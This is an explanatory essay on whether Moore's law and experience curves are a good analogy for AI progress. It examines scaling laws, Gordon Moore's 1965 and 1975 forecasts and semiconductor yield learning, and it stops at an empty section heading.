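# Moore's Law as an Analogy for AI Progress

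## Moore's law, experience curves and what the comparison with AI claims

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady interval. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, put the interval at one year in 1965 and revised it to about two years in 1975. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that holds electronic components and the wiring that joins them. Most of the components are transistors, tiny switches that turn a current on or off, and a processor does all its arithmetic by switching them. When engineers make the components smaller, more of them fit on a chip and each one costs less.

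Moore's law is an observed trend, not a law of nature. Moore described the progress manufacturers had made so far and projected it ten years ahead. The trend continued for decades beyond that. Transistor counts grew more than ten-million-fold in under fifty years, roughly equivalent to 24 doublings at two-year intervals, although the pace has slowed since about 2010. Writers on AI have used the law as a benchmark for the speed of progress and, more ambitiously, as a reason to expect AI trends to last.

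### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in every period of equal length, so its doubling time, the time it takes to double, is constant. A doubling time of d months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year, so 24 months gives about 1.41x a year and 4 months gives 8x. Over four years, these rates produce growth of 4x and 4,096x.

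| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.41x | 5.7x |
| 18 months | 1.59x | 10x |
| 7 months | 3.3x | 380x |
| 6 months | 4x | 1,024x |
| 4 months | 8x | 32,768x |

A Moore-type trend is any measure, in any technology, that improves by a constant percentage per unit of time. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) warns that people tend to expect change to follow a straight line, and so underrate a process in which each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. This is a good warning about exponential trends that continue, but it doesn't help us decide whether a particular trend will continue.

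### Wright's law

In 1936 the aerospace engineer Theodore Paul Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by 20% each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law, or the experience curve, is the general version: unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, meaning everything made so far, doubles. As a formula:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−w)

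Here a is the cost of the first unit, and w fixes how quickly cost falls. Each doubling of production multiplies cost by 2^(−w). Suppose cost falls by 20% per doubling. Then 2^(−w) = 0.8, which makes w about 0.32. Ten doublings mean 1,024 times as much cumulative production, and they multiply the cost by 0.8 ten times over, which leaves about 11% of it. The 20% is the cost decline per doubling. (Economists also call it the learning rate, a phrase that in machine learning names the size of the steps in which training adjusts a model.)

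Solar panels are the standard modern example of an experience curve. According to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, their price fell from $106 to $0.38 per watt over more than four decades, dropping 20% with each doubling of installed capacity.

Moore's law relates progress to time and Wright's law relates it to cumulative production, but the two can be hard to tell apart. If cumulative production doubles every two years, a 20% cost decline per doubling is also a 20% decline every two years, or about 11% a year, which is a Moore-type trend. Our World in Data therefore describes Moore's observation as a special case of Wright's. The two diverge when production stops growing exponentially. A factory that makes a thousand units every year doubles its cumulative production in the second year, but the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four. Each doubling still cuts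 cost by 20%, but takes longer to reach, so extrapolating such a cost by date assumes that production will keep growing as fast as before.

Falling prices raise demand, so an experience curve could appear because lower prices increase production, rather than because production experience lowers prices. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer addressed this problem by studying weapons production in the Second World War, when the war, rather than price, drove government demand. Prices fell as production experience rose sharply, and the decline slowed when demand shrank after the war. This supports the view that experience lowers costs, at least for goods of that kind. But most technologies do not follow the curve. Our World in Data lists bicycles, fridges and coal power plants among those whose prices have not fallen exponentially with production, despite their long production records.

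Where the curve does hold, much of the improvement comes from engineering learning rather than new science. Engineering learning means getting better at a known approach through accumulated experience and deliberate experiment. It produces process knowledge, which is what an organisation knows about making a thing work reliably, much of it unwritten. In a chip factory, the most visible result is a higher yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. If a batch of 400 chips costs $4,000 to make and a quarter of them work, each working chip costs $40. If three quarters work, each costs about $13, even though the chip's design is the same.

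### Compute, algorithms and scaling laws

Modern AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, using examples, to reduce the model's errors. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a developer needs less training compute to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches last year's score with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled.

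*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), breaks the growth of the past decade into factors. Better hardware raised compute per dollar by about 1.5x a year, and developers increased their spending on hardware by about 2.5x a year. Together, these increased the compute used in the largest training runs by about 4x a year. Algorithmic efficiency improved by a further 3x a year. Multiplying all three rates gives 11.25x a year, which the report rounds down to 10x a year of what it calls effective compute, cautioning that every factor is uncertain.

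A scaling law describes how a model's error falls as training compute grows. It has the same mathematical form as Wright's law, a power law, with error in place of cost and compute in place of cumulative production. If the exponent is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), a cut of about 11%, and cutting the error by another 11% takes ten times as much compute again. Genewein and colleagues report that such laws have predicted performance well over limited ranges, but that simple versions sometimes break down. The formula doesn't include time, so it doesn't predict whether or when anyone will buy the compute.

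### Three claims that share a name

Public comparisons with Moore's law often mix several ideas. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at a conference in May 2024 that scaling laws were driving an "intelligence revolution" as Moore's law had helped to drive the information revolution, and he gave them a doubling time of six months, according to CRN's *Microsoft Build 2024*. A scaling law has no doubling time, so the six months must refer to something else, presumably the growth of compute or of performance. That November, he said that performance itself had doubled every 18 months, "just like Moore's Law", and was now doubling every six months or so, as Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Ignite* reported. Around the same time, Analytics India Magazine quoted him making the more modest claim that scaling laws "are not physical laws" but observations that have held, as Moore's law did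 for a long time.

One claim is that AI improves because chips improve. Its best-known version is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and argued that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge. A program using massive search defeated the world chess champion in 1997, search and self-play succeeded in Go about twenty years later, and statistical methods won out in speech recognition. Sutton wrote that the ultimate reason is Moore's law, or more exactly the exponentially falling cost of computation. This claim treats Moore's law as a cause of AI progress rather than an analogy for it.

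The contribution of cheaper computation to AI progress depends on the period. At 1.5x a year for six decades, compute per dollar grows more than thirty-billion-fold, so Sutton's emphasis on it is easy to understand. Over the last decade, however, cheaper computation accounted for only about a sixth of the growth in effective compute, and spending and better algorithms accounted for the rest. These shares are calculated from logarithms because the factors that Genewein and colleagues list multiply.

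The comparison also claims that AI's trends are exponential, as the chip trend was, and plenty of evidence supports this. O'Neill and colleagues fitted exponential curves to a range of AI measures and found many of them rising faster than Moore's law. Training compute at the frontier doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024, and the smallest model able to solve a given hard problem halved in size every three months. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that the length of task a model can complete had doubled about every seven months over six years. AI Digest's *A new Moore's Law for AI agents* took its title from this result. The American Bazaar reported that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, spoke of a "Moore's law for intelligence" in India in 2026.

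Different processes can produce the same curve, so its shape alone settles little about the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) illustrates this with a model that splits AI progress into two technologies, the base model and the reasoning that developers later added to it. In this account, base models improved exponentially until about 2023, then levelled off because further scaling cost too much, and reasoning took over. The combined curve is qualitatively consistent with METR's data, but it would flatten if no new breakthrough followed. A qualitative fit is a weak test and does not show that this account is right, but it does show that someone can accept every data point and still reject the extrapolation. The futurist Ray Kurzweil is at the other extreme. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) recounts that he followed the writer Vernor Vinge in taking the chip curve as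 a template for technology in general, then extended it back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, although better yield in chip factories cannot explain a trend that began so long before chips.

The remaining claim, which is the actual analogy, is that AI's trends will last because the causes that sustained the chip trend also operate in AI. This could be true even if chips stopped improving, provided that AI developers kept learning from their own engineering work. Perfectly exponential trends in AI so far would not be enough to establish it.

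### The form of the argument

An argument by analogy starts from a source case, which people know well, and a target case, which they know less well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form. The source resembles the target in certain known respects; the source has some further feature; therefore the target plausibly has that feature too, or one like it. Known differences count against the conclusion if they bear on it. For chips and AI the argument looks like this:

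| | Chips (source case) | AI (target case) |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarity | Component counts doubled at a steady interval | Training compute and task length have doubled at steady intervals |
| Shared cause | Engineering learning, shared industry targets, growing research effort | The same or equivalent causes, which the argument has to establish |
| Known difference | Doubling took about two years | Doubling takes months |
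| Conclusion | The trend lasted about half a century | The trend will last |

The row for the shared cause matters most. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might well have inhabitants, since they orbit the sun as the Earth does, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. These similarities were real but were weak evidence of life. The philosopher Mary Hesse required the known similarities to be causally linked, in the source case, to the feature that the argument carries over. To meet that condition here, AI must share whatever caused the chip trend to last, and a straight line on a logarithmic chart is not such a cause.

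Her condition may be too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Benjamin Franklin, who listed a dozen properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. With no causal account to connect them, he inferred that metal points would attract lightning too, and then called for the experiment. So a resemblance in shape gives some reason to investigate. It also gives more support to a forecast of two more years of growth than to a forecast of fifty, which is a much stronger claim.

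To show more than a resemblance between Moore's law and AI progress, one has to specify what quantity doubles, what drives the doubling, what each further doubling costs, and what would end it.

For chips, the quantity is a count of physical objects, but AI progress could be measured in many ways, and the choice matters. O'Neill and colleagues infer from a seven-month doubling in task length that AI systems become over three times more capable each year. But there is no agreed unit of capability, and a model that can handle tasks three times as long is not three times as capable in any obvious sense. O'Neill and colleagues also note that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute would bring exponential growth in capabilities, only linear growth, or something in between.

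The evidence is divided on what drives AI progress. Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to the accumulation of many small changes, which resembles engineering learning. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* attributes much of the recent growth to one large innovation, reasoning. Both could be right, since the first concerns the compute needed for a fixed score over a decade and the second concerns new capabilities of the best models. But they lead to different forecasts. Many small improvements tend to average out into a steady trend, while there is no comparable reason to expect breakthroughs at regular intervals.

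Moore's law and AI progress seem to differ most in cost. Under Rock's law, a rule of thumb in the chip industry, the price of a new factory doubles every four years, which is less than a sixfold increase in a decade. Investment in AI hardware grows 2.5x a year, so it doubles about every nine months and would grow about 9,500-fold in a decade. The comparison is rough because one figure is for a single plant and the other is for total spending, but no industry can sustain growth of 2.5x a year for half a century. Progress also depends on research effort. Research productivity, the rate of progress per unit of research effort, can fall while progress looks steady if the number of researchers grows fast enough to make up for it.

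*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the largest training runs can grow roughly another 10,000x before they reach limits on power and other inputs, with chip production, scarce data and hardware latency as possible barriers after that. A factor of 10,000 is a little over 13 doublings, which would take more than 26 years at the pace of Moore's law but less than seven at 4x a year.

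## Gordon Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

In 1965 *Electronics* magazine asked Gordon Moore, who directed research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, to predict the industry's next ten years. Integrated circuits were then so expensive that the military was their main buyer. Moore recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* (2006) that the one message he wanted to get across was that integrated circuits were going to be the cheap way to make electronics.

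Potential customers doubted this, partly because of yield. Only 10 to 20% of the transistors that manufacturers made worked. Sceptics reasoned that a circuit of eight transistors works only if all eight do, so even at 20% each, fewer than three circuits in a million would work (0.2^8). But Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, reported that ordinary integrated circuits already had yields comparable with those of individual devices.

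### The cheapest number of components

Moore's argument starts with the cost of making a chip. Processing and packaging a piece of silicon cost about the same whether it held five components or twenty, so for simple circuits the cost per component (a transistor, resistor, diode or capacitor) was almost inversely proportional to the number of components. But each added component might be faulty, and one fault can ruin the chip. Beyond a certain number, yields fall so sharply that the cost per working component rises again. So at any time, a particular number of components per chip makes each one cheapest.

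To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose a chip costs $10 to make, however many components it has, and each component has a 2% chance of a fault that ruins the whole chip. The last two columns show what happens when engineers halve that chance.

| Components per chip | Yield, 2% fault rate | Cost per working component | Yield, 1% fault rate | Cost per working component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
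| 10 | 82% | $1.22 | 90% | $1.11 |
| 50 | 36% | $0.55 | 61% | $0.33 |
| 100 | 13% | $0.75 | 37% | $0.27 |
| 200 | 2% | $2.84 | 13% | $0.37 |

At the higher fault rate, the cost per component is lowest on a chip with about 50 components. Halving the fault rate raises that number to about 100 and halves the cost per component. Real faults are less regular, but the example explains why better manufacturing led to larger chips as well as cheaper ones.

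Moore estimated that the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component was about ten in 1962 and had reached 50 by 1965. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much. Two other engineers, Harry Knowles of Westinghouse and Bernard Murphy of Bell Labs, had independently noticed in 1964 that such an optimum existed. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Is This Really the Anniversary of Moore's Law?*, they analyzed only the optimum at the time, while Moore projected how it would change.

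Moore based his projection on actual chips rather than cost curves. He reasoned that costs rose so steeply past the minimum that the most complex chip on the market would never be much more complex than the cheapest one, so he could use either. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, his original graph had only five points. The series began with a single transistor in 1959, and the version he published ended with a Fairchild device of about 60 components that was not yet on sale. The points lay close to a line that doubled every year. Six doublings from one component give 64, which matches the 1965 device, and ten more give 65,536, the source of his forecast of 65,000 components by 1975.

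Moore forecast the number of components per chip at which each component would cost least, not the largest chip that anyone could build. A manufacturer willing to pay more per component could always have built a larger one. Moore also wrote that it might be cheaper to build large systems from smaller circuits in separate packages. Later accounts that treat Moore's law as a statement about what technology can do leave out these economics.

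He also looked for anything that might stop the trend before 1975. Existing methods could place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, which allows 250,000 to the square inch, so 65,000 would fit in about a quarter of a square inch. He expected heat to be manageable because smaller circuits could run faster at the same power per unit area. He also saw no fundamental obstacle to a 100% yield. Moore, a chemist by training, noted that thermodynamics often limits the yield of chemical reactions but not of chip-making. He thought manufacturers could reach 100% without fundamental research or new processes, writing that "only the engineering effort is needed."

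For the comparison with AI, this remark matters more than the line on the graph. Five points on a logarithmic chart are weak evidence for ten more years of growth. The forecast is better supported when someone who knows the production process can list the remaining obstacles and explain why known methods will overcome them.

### Splitting the trend into its sources

By 1975 Moore had co-founded Intel, and component counts had followed his 1965 forecast fairly well. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), he extended the forecast and also asked where the growth since 1959 had come from.

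Chips had grown to about 20 times their earlier area. Manufacturers had also learned to draw finer lines. A component's area shrinks with the square of its width, so going from lines of about 25 micrometres to lines of 5 raises density 25-fold. Moore fitted a curve to the whole period and put the gain at about 32-fold. Together, larger chips and finer lines accounted for a 640-fold rise (20 × 32). Yearly doubling since 1959 implied a rise of about 65,000-fold, and Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning better use of the surface. Engineers had cut the space used for wiring and for insulating components from one another, and had made the components themselves as small as the process allowed.

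Counting doublings makes the three sources easier to compare.

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20x | 4.3 | 27% |
| Finer lines | 32x | 5.0 | 31% |
| Cleverness | about 100x | 6.7 | 42% |
| All three | about 65,000x | 16 | 100% |

Moore then asked how long each source could last. Chip size depended on the density of harmful defects, and he saw nothing fundamental about them, so manufacturers could keep reducing them for as long as it was profitable. Line widths could also shrink much further. Laboratories had made single devices with features smaller than a micrometre, which suggested that finer lines could contribute at least as much again as they had in the previous fifteen years.

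Cleverness was different because it consisted largely of removing wasted space, which would eventually run out. The most complex chip on Moore's graph, a charge-coupled device (CCD), had little left. It was a memory that stored information as packets of charge and passed them from one position to the next. Its active areas lay side by side, with no contacts to individual components inside the array. Moore thought better packing could add at most another factor of four, or two doublings.

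Moore forecast that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade, because losing a source that had supplied about half the doublings would cut the doublings per year by about half. He had rounded the figure. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, a 1995 review of his own record, he said that larger chips and finer lines had really supplied "more like 60 percent" rather than half, but that he hadn't trusted the data enough to insist on the difference.

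### How the forecasts turned out

Moore forecast that the slowdown would not start until 1980 because he knew Intel had a CCD memory four times as large almost ready to announce and was working on another four times larger than that. He expected these to continue the old trend for a few more years.

Neither reached the market. Engineers discovered that memory chips were losing bits at random and traced the fault to alpha radiation from the packaging material. CCDs were especially sensitive to it, for the same reason that they make good image sensors, and Intel abandoned them as memories. The growth rate fell at once, about five years earlier than Moore had predicted. "I knew too much," Moore wrote. If he had relied on his decomposition and ignored the product plans, he would have got the date right as well.

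The new growth rate was about what Moore had forecast, and his unrounded figures would have been even closer. They gave a 640-fold rise over 16 years, or a doubling every 21 months. In 1995 he expected 64-megabit memory chips to go on sale that year or the next, compared with 16-kilobit chips in 1975. That is twelve doublings in 20 or 21 years, or one every 20 to 21 months. Moore noted that growth had stayed closer to the combined trend in chip size and line width than to his two-year figure.

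The 1965 forecast was less accurate than its reputation suggests. Ilkka Tuomi points out in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that the CCD memory of 1975 had 16,384 bits and appeared on Moore's graph at about 32,000 components, although Moore calculated as if it had about 64,000. So no chip with 65,000 components existed in 1975. Intel also discontinued the CCD within months, so it was probably not the chip with the cheapest components either. Intel's 8080 processor, from the same period, had only 4,500 transistors.

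These criticisms are fair, but some are more serious than others. Reaching 32,000 instead of 65,000 means nine doublings in ten years where Moore had predicted ten, a small error for a forecast of thousandfold growth. The correction barely affects the 1975 decomposition. Cleverness accounts for a factor of about 50 instead of 100, and its share of the doublings drops from 42% to 38%. The criticism about cost is more serious. Moore had predicted which chip would be cheapest per component, but in 1975 he checked the prediction against the most complex chip he could find, which is a poor test of his original claim.

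### One law or several

The change of yardstick was the first of several.

| Version | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | Components on the chip with the lowest cost per component | One year |
| Moore, 1975 | Components on the most complex chips | One year, slowing to two by about 1980 |
| Moore, 1979 | The largest number of components that technology allows | One year at first, two years since the mid-1970s |
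| Popular versions since the 1980s | Transistors, processing power or computing power per dollar | 18 months |

On this evidence, "Moore's law" can look like a series of different laws under one name. When the industry changed, someone restated the law to fit, and the new version kept the old one's reputation. This makes it appear that a single prediction has held for decades. *It's Time to Redefine Moore's Law Again* (2017) describes the law as a fluid idea that cannot end because it merely takes new forms. Tuomi is harsher and argues that it was never valid.

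Moore's 1979 version shows how revising the law can make it much harder to refute. That year he acknowledged that between 1965 and 1968 the industry had failed to make chips as complex as his curve implied. Packages could not carry enough connections, and designers struggled to find products that needed so many components. He now presented the curve as a limit, and most of the Intel chips he plotted beneath it had a tenth, a hundredth or even a thousandth of the components it allowed. An ordinary chip that fell far below the curve therefore no longer counted as a counterexample.

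The 18-month version does not fit Intel's transistor counts. Tuomi compared Intel's first microprocessor, which had 2,250 transistors in 1971, with the Pentium 4 of 2000, which had 42 million. Doubling every 18 months would have produced about 1.5 billion. Moore denied ever having given the 18-month figure, which may have originated with an Intel colleague who combined the two-year doubling with rising clock speeds. Doubling every two years would have produced about 52 million, only a quarter too high after 29 years. The data Tuomi uses against the popular law therefore support Moore's own version quite well over the whole period, although the pace varied within it. Tuomi's fitted trends show processors doubling every 22 months in their first decade, then every 33 months, and then every 54 months through the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. The count caught up with the two-year trend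 only when Intel began to put more memory on the same piece of silicon as the processor.

Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975 both gave numbers and dates in advance, so each can be judged separately, however the law was later redefined. The first was off by a factor of two after ten years. The second had the wrong date for the slowdown but roughly the right rate for the next twenty years. It also predicted the slowdown before it happened and gave a reason for it, so it was not a revision made after the first forecast had failed. Moore knew about products that his competitors and customers had not seen, which makes the final point on each graph less impressive. But this knowledge covered only a few years ahead, and in 1975 it made his forecast worse.

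Moore's 1965 forecast covered only ten years, and he revised it in 1975, so he did not correctly predict half a century of growth in 1965. A forecast that kept the 1965 rate after 1975 would have had component counts growing about a million-fold by 1995. Component counts on memory chips actually grew about 4,000-fold, so the forecast would have been about 250 times too high, even though growth was exponential throughout.

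### Asking how long each source can last

Moore made his 1975 forecast by splitting the trend into its three sources, asking what would limit each one, and combining those that would continue into a new rate. The straight line on his graph showed no sign of a slowdown. He could foresee the slowdown only because one of the sources was about to run out.

Splitting a trend into parts does not help if the forecaster then extends each part without thinking. In the same 1975 speech, Moore remarked that wafers, the discs of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips, had grown about as fast as the chips and could be expected to keep doing so. A colleague later worked out that this implied a wafer 57 inches across by 2000. The large wafers the industry adopted measured 300 millimetres, or about 12 inches. Moore had also once been too pessimistic about wafer size. At Fairchild around 1959, he had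 convinced himself that yields would fall to zero on any wafer wider than three quarters of an inch.

Moore was also wrong about optics. In 1995 he could not see how conventional optical equipment would print features smaller than 0.18 micrometres, though he admitted that some people, himself included, had said the same about one micrometre. A decade later Intel was introducing a process at half that size, while engineers were still developing the extreme-ultraviolet machines meant to replace the existing equipment. His limit on cleverness held because wasted space on a chip cannot fall below zero, but his limit on optics was based on what he and his colleagues did not yet know how to do. Limits of that kind have often proved wrong in the chip industry.

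The parts of a forecast also have to agree with one another. Moore recalled a panel in 1964 at which one executive predicted that the industry would produce 750 million logic gates a year, another that a single wafer would hold 250,000 of them, and a third that a processed wafer would cost $10. Together, these predictions implied that the whole industry would need 3,000 wafers a year, at a total cost of $30,000. Moore had thought the prediction about annual production perceptive and the one about gates per wafer ridiculous, but the industry did fit 250,000 gates on a wafer, and it produced far more than 750 million gates a year.

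By 1995 Moore was more worried about money than about physics. A piece of production equipment had cost about $12,000 when Intel began in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million, while new factories cost more than $2 billion each. Capital costs were rising much faster than the industry's revenue, which could not catch up for long. The semiconductor industry accounted for about 0.1% of world output in 1986, and its growth trend implied 1% by about 2005, 10% by about 2025 and the entire world economy by the middle of the century. Moore said that much more than 1% would surprise him, and he concluded that finances would increasingly determine the pace of technical progress. This limit is more like the one on wasted space than the one on optics, because no industry can exceed the whole of world output.

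The same exercise is possible for AI. Of the three sources of growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues list, spending has the clearest limit. If spending levelled off while computation kept getting cheaper and algorithms kept improving at their old rates, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of about 11-fold, and its doubling time would lengthen from about three and a half months to five and a half. That would still be much faster than chips ever improved, but a forecast that extended the old rate would be too high by a factor of almost 100 after five years.

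## How chip factories learned to make fewer faulty chips

Moore thought that engineering effort alone could bring yields close to 100%. A simple formula shows how much depended on this:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Here Y is the yield, A is the area of a chip in square centimetres, and D is the number of harmful defects per square centimetre. A × D is the average number of harmful defects per chip. If defects land at random and a single one ruins a chip, the yield is the chance that a chip has none, which is exp(−A × D). Real defects tend to cluster, so more chips work than the formula predicts, but yield still falls as A or D rises.

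The last column of the table compares one 4 cm² chip with four 1 cm² chips, which take up the same amount of silicon.

| Defects per cm² | Yield, 1 cm² chip | Yield, 4 cm² chip | Cost of one large working chip relative to four small ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 2% | 20x |
| 0.5 | 61% | 14% | 4.5x |
| 0.1 | 90% | 67% | 1.35x |

With one defect per square centimetre, a circuit costs 20 times as much on one large chip as on four small ones. With a tenth as many defects, the large chip costs only 35% more, and the buyer no longer has to package four chips and wire them together. This is why the low point of Moore's cost curve moved towards larger chips as factories reduced defects.

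On this formula, yield stays constant if defect density falls as fast as chip area grows. Keeping yields constant through the 20-fold growth in chip area that Moore reported for 1959 to 1975 therefore required a 20-fold cut in defect density. Finer lines made the task harder, because a particle too small to damage a wide line can break a narrow one. *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) put the smallest features of the time at 0.35 micrometres wide, compared with about 100 for a human hair.

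*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as much as 90% of output can be faulty early in a new chip's production, and that the share can fall below 10% with experience. Raising the yield, which is the share of chips that work, from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of each working chip to a ninth. The paper cites an OECD estimate that yield accounted for roughly 80% of the cost of making a 64K memory chip (about 64,000 bits) in 1982.

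### Finding and fixing defects

A factory builds a chip in layers on a wafer, through more than a hundred main steps such as coating, patterning, etching and cleaning. These consist of hundreds of smaller operations, and Appleyard and colleagues write that many depend on "art and know-how rather than science". Some faults come from stray particles. Others occur when a step exceeds its physical tolerances. These are a more serious problem in new processes, because engineers don't yet know which settings matter.

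Suppose chips near the edge of every wafer keep failing. Engineers compare the pattern of failures with the machine records and suspect an etching step. They etch a batch of test wafers at a different temperature, wait for them to pass through the remaining steps, and test the finished chips. If more of them work and nothing else has got worse, the engineers write the new temperature into the recipe, the list of settings the machines follow. They have to check the whole process because changing one step can cause problems in another.

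Learning is therefore slow when test results take a long time to come back. Appleyard and colleagues followed a memory manufacturer with this problem, which they called Supreme Technologies to hide its identity. Its development plant had at most one each of several critical machines, so experiments had to queue. It also sent chips abroad for packaging, where its small test batches got low priority, and reliability tests could not start until the chips returned. About 90% of the steps in its new process were new, compared with a more typical 50–55%. The company planned to have the process running within two years, but it took about three. Managers concluded that they should have tried a less ambitious process first, on a smaller version of an existing chip.

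Another company in the study, given the pseudonym Multiplex Electronics, tried to keep at least 70% of its steps and equipment from one process generation to the next. It also made the first version of each new product on a process it already knew. When something went wrong, fewer new things could have caused it.

Perfecting a process before production also costs money, because chip prices fall quickly. Appleyard and colleagues simulated the losses of companies making 4-megabit memory chips and found that entering the market late generally cost them more than starting with poor yields. Companies therefore had good reason to begin production with an imperfect process and improve it in the factory, even though mistakes cost more there.

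### Copying a process to another factory

Engineers who get a process working in one factory may not know which features of that factory it depends on. Intel therefore adopted a policy called "Copy Exactly". When it moved a process to another plant, it copied the whole system, including the lengths of the pipes and the placement of the equipment. The economist David Mowery described the policy at a workshop reported in the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002).

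Any difference between the plants might cause faults, because engineers don't understand the process fully enough to calculate the effect of laying the pipes differently. Exact copying carries over process knowledge that nobody has written down, including details whose importance nobody has noticed, along with many details that make no difference. Mowery called this "pre-scientific problem solving" and compared the state of chip-making with the chemicals industry of the 1940s and 1950s, before computer simulation changed how companies developed their processes.

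*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) found that some of what engineers learn while developing a process is specific to the place where they learn it, and is effectively lost when the process moves. Companies introduced new technologies more successfully when they had dedicated development plants, when those plants were close to the factories, and when both had the same equipment. This fits the reasoning behind Copy Exactly, although companies that duplicate equipment may also be better run in other ways.

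Some knowledge has to be passed on in person. Multiplex brought production staff to its development site for six months to a year before transferring a process. It also gave the receiving plant a large binder of specifications, including a section on failure patterns for troubleshooting. The plant needed compelling data to get an exception. The company took about six years to fully implement its duplication policy. IBM's engineers took a less rigid approach and regularly compared the causes of yield loss on the 64K chip at their plants in Sindelfingen and Burlington. They attributed higher yields at both plants to these exchanges and hard work.

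### How fast costs fell with experience

Irwin and Klenow measured how experience affected cost using quarterly data from 1974 to 1992. The data covered 32 companies and seven generations of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, from chips holding about 4,000 bits (4K) to those holding about 16 million (16M). They had no data on the companies' costs, so they inferred the costs from prices, market shares and an estimate of how strongly demand responds to price.

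Prices alone would have been misleading, because they can fall even when costs don't. The first company to sell a new chip has no competitors and can charge a large margin, which shrinks as others enter the market, sometimes as many as 20. The average price of a 256K chip fell from a high of $196 to a low of $1.27, according to *Learning-by-Doing and Cannibalization Effects at Multi-Vintage Firms* (Siebert, 2010). This drop of about 150-fold is far larger than the ninefold saving from raising yield from 10% to 90%.

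Irwin and Klenow found that costs fell by an average of 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, with estimates for individual chips ranging from 10% to 27%. The commonly used figure had been 28%, which a government report took from a 1974 magazine article and a study of prices between 1964 and 1975.

The estimates for some chips were less reliable than the average suggests. When Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to change with time as well as with production, the average was still 18%, but one estimate for the 1M chip dropped from 18% to about 1%. The model fitted that chip's data much better with time included, and experience then explained almost nothing. Leaving time out can therefore make experience seem responsible for a decline in costs that had other causes, which is the usual difficulty in separating Moore's law from Wright's law.

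A company learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one. Its experience was therefore roughly its own cumulative output plus 0.3 times everyone else's. For example, if a company had made 10 million chips and its rivals had made 90 million, its experience was equivalent to making 37 million chips, and most of that, 27 million, came from its rivals' production. Knowledge spread just as well between countries as within them. Irwin and Klenow couldn't establish how it spread, but engineers changing jobs, joint ventures and informal exchanges are all possible explanations.

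Cumulative production may also be a proxy for deliberate work to improve yields. Hatch and Mowery argue that this work, rather than volume itself, produced the learning. Appleyard and colleagues summarise a 1995 draft by the same pair that used factories' defect densities, which are more direct evidence than prices. In that draft, defects fell faster when managers assigned more engineers to experiments and problem-solving. New processes drew engineers away from older ones in the same factory, and learning on the older ones suffered. If production alone drove learning, moving the engineers would not have had this effect.

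Volume still matters to learning, because some faults appear only at commercial volumes and each improvement saves more money when a factory makes more chips. Wright's law can therefore describe chip costs well even if most of the improvement comes from engineers' experiments. Its fit doesn't show that a factory could learn just as fast without the engineers, and the same caution applies to know-how in AI laboratories.

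### Disagreement over the size of the effect

The economist Ralph Siebert questioned estimates of learning that treat each generation of chips as a separate business. Most DRAM makers sold several generations at once. When a company sold more 256K chips, it lost some sales of its own 64K chips, so it had a reason to hold back production. Leaving this out of a model can lead to wrong conclusions about the company's output decisions, and therefore about how much it was learning.

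*Learning by doing and multiproduction effects over the life cycle* (Siebert, 2002) found that accounting for companies making several products lowered the estimated cost decline per doubling for 64K chips from 51% to 28%. In Siebert's 2010 paper, the same adjustment raised the estimate for 256K chips from 11.7% to 20.9%, although the difference was significant only at about the 10% level. An earlier version, Siebert (2000), also found faster learning for companies with several products.

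The papers study different chips and use different models, so they do not contradict each other outright. For instance, the 2002 model estimated how strongly companies competed, while the 2010 model assumed a particular form of competition. Such choices matter because economists see prices but not costs, so a model that overestimates profit margins will underestimate costs.

Siebert's preferred estimates were 28% for the 64K chip and 20.9% for the 256K chip, while Irwin and Klenow's main estimates were 22.9% and 19.8%. This disagreement is a good reason to distrust any precise figure, but it gives little reason to doubt that experience lowered costs.

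### From one generation to the next

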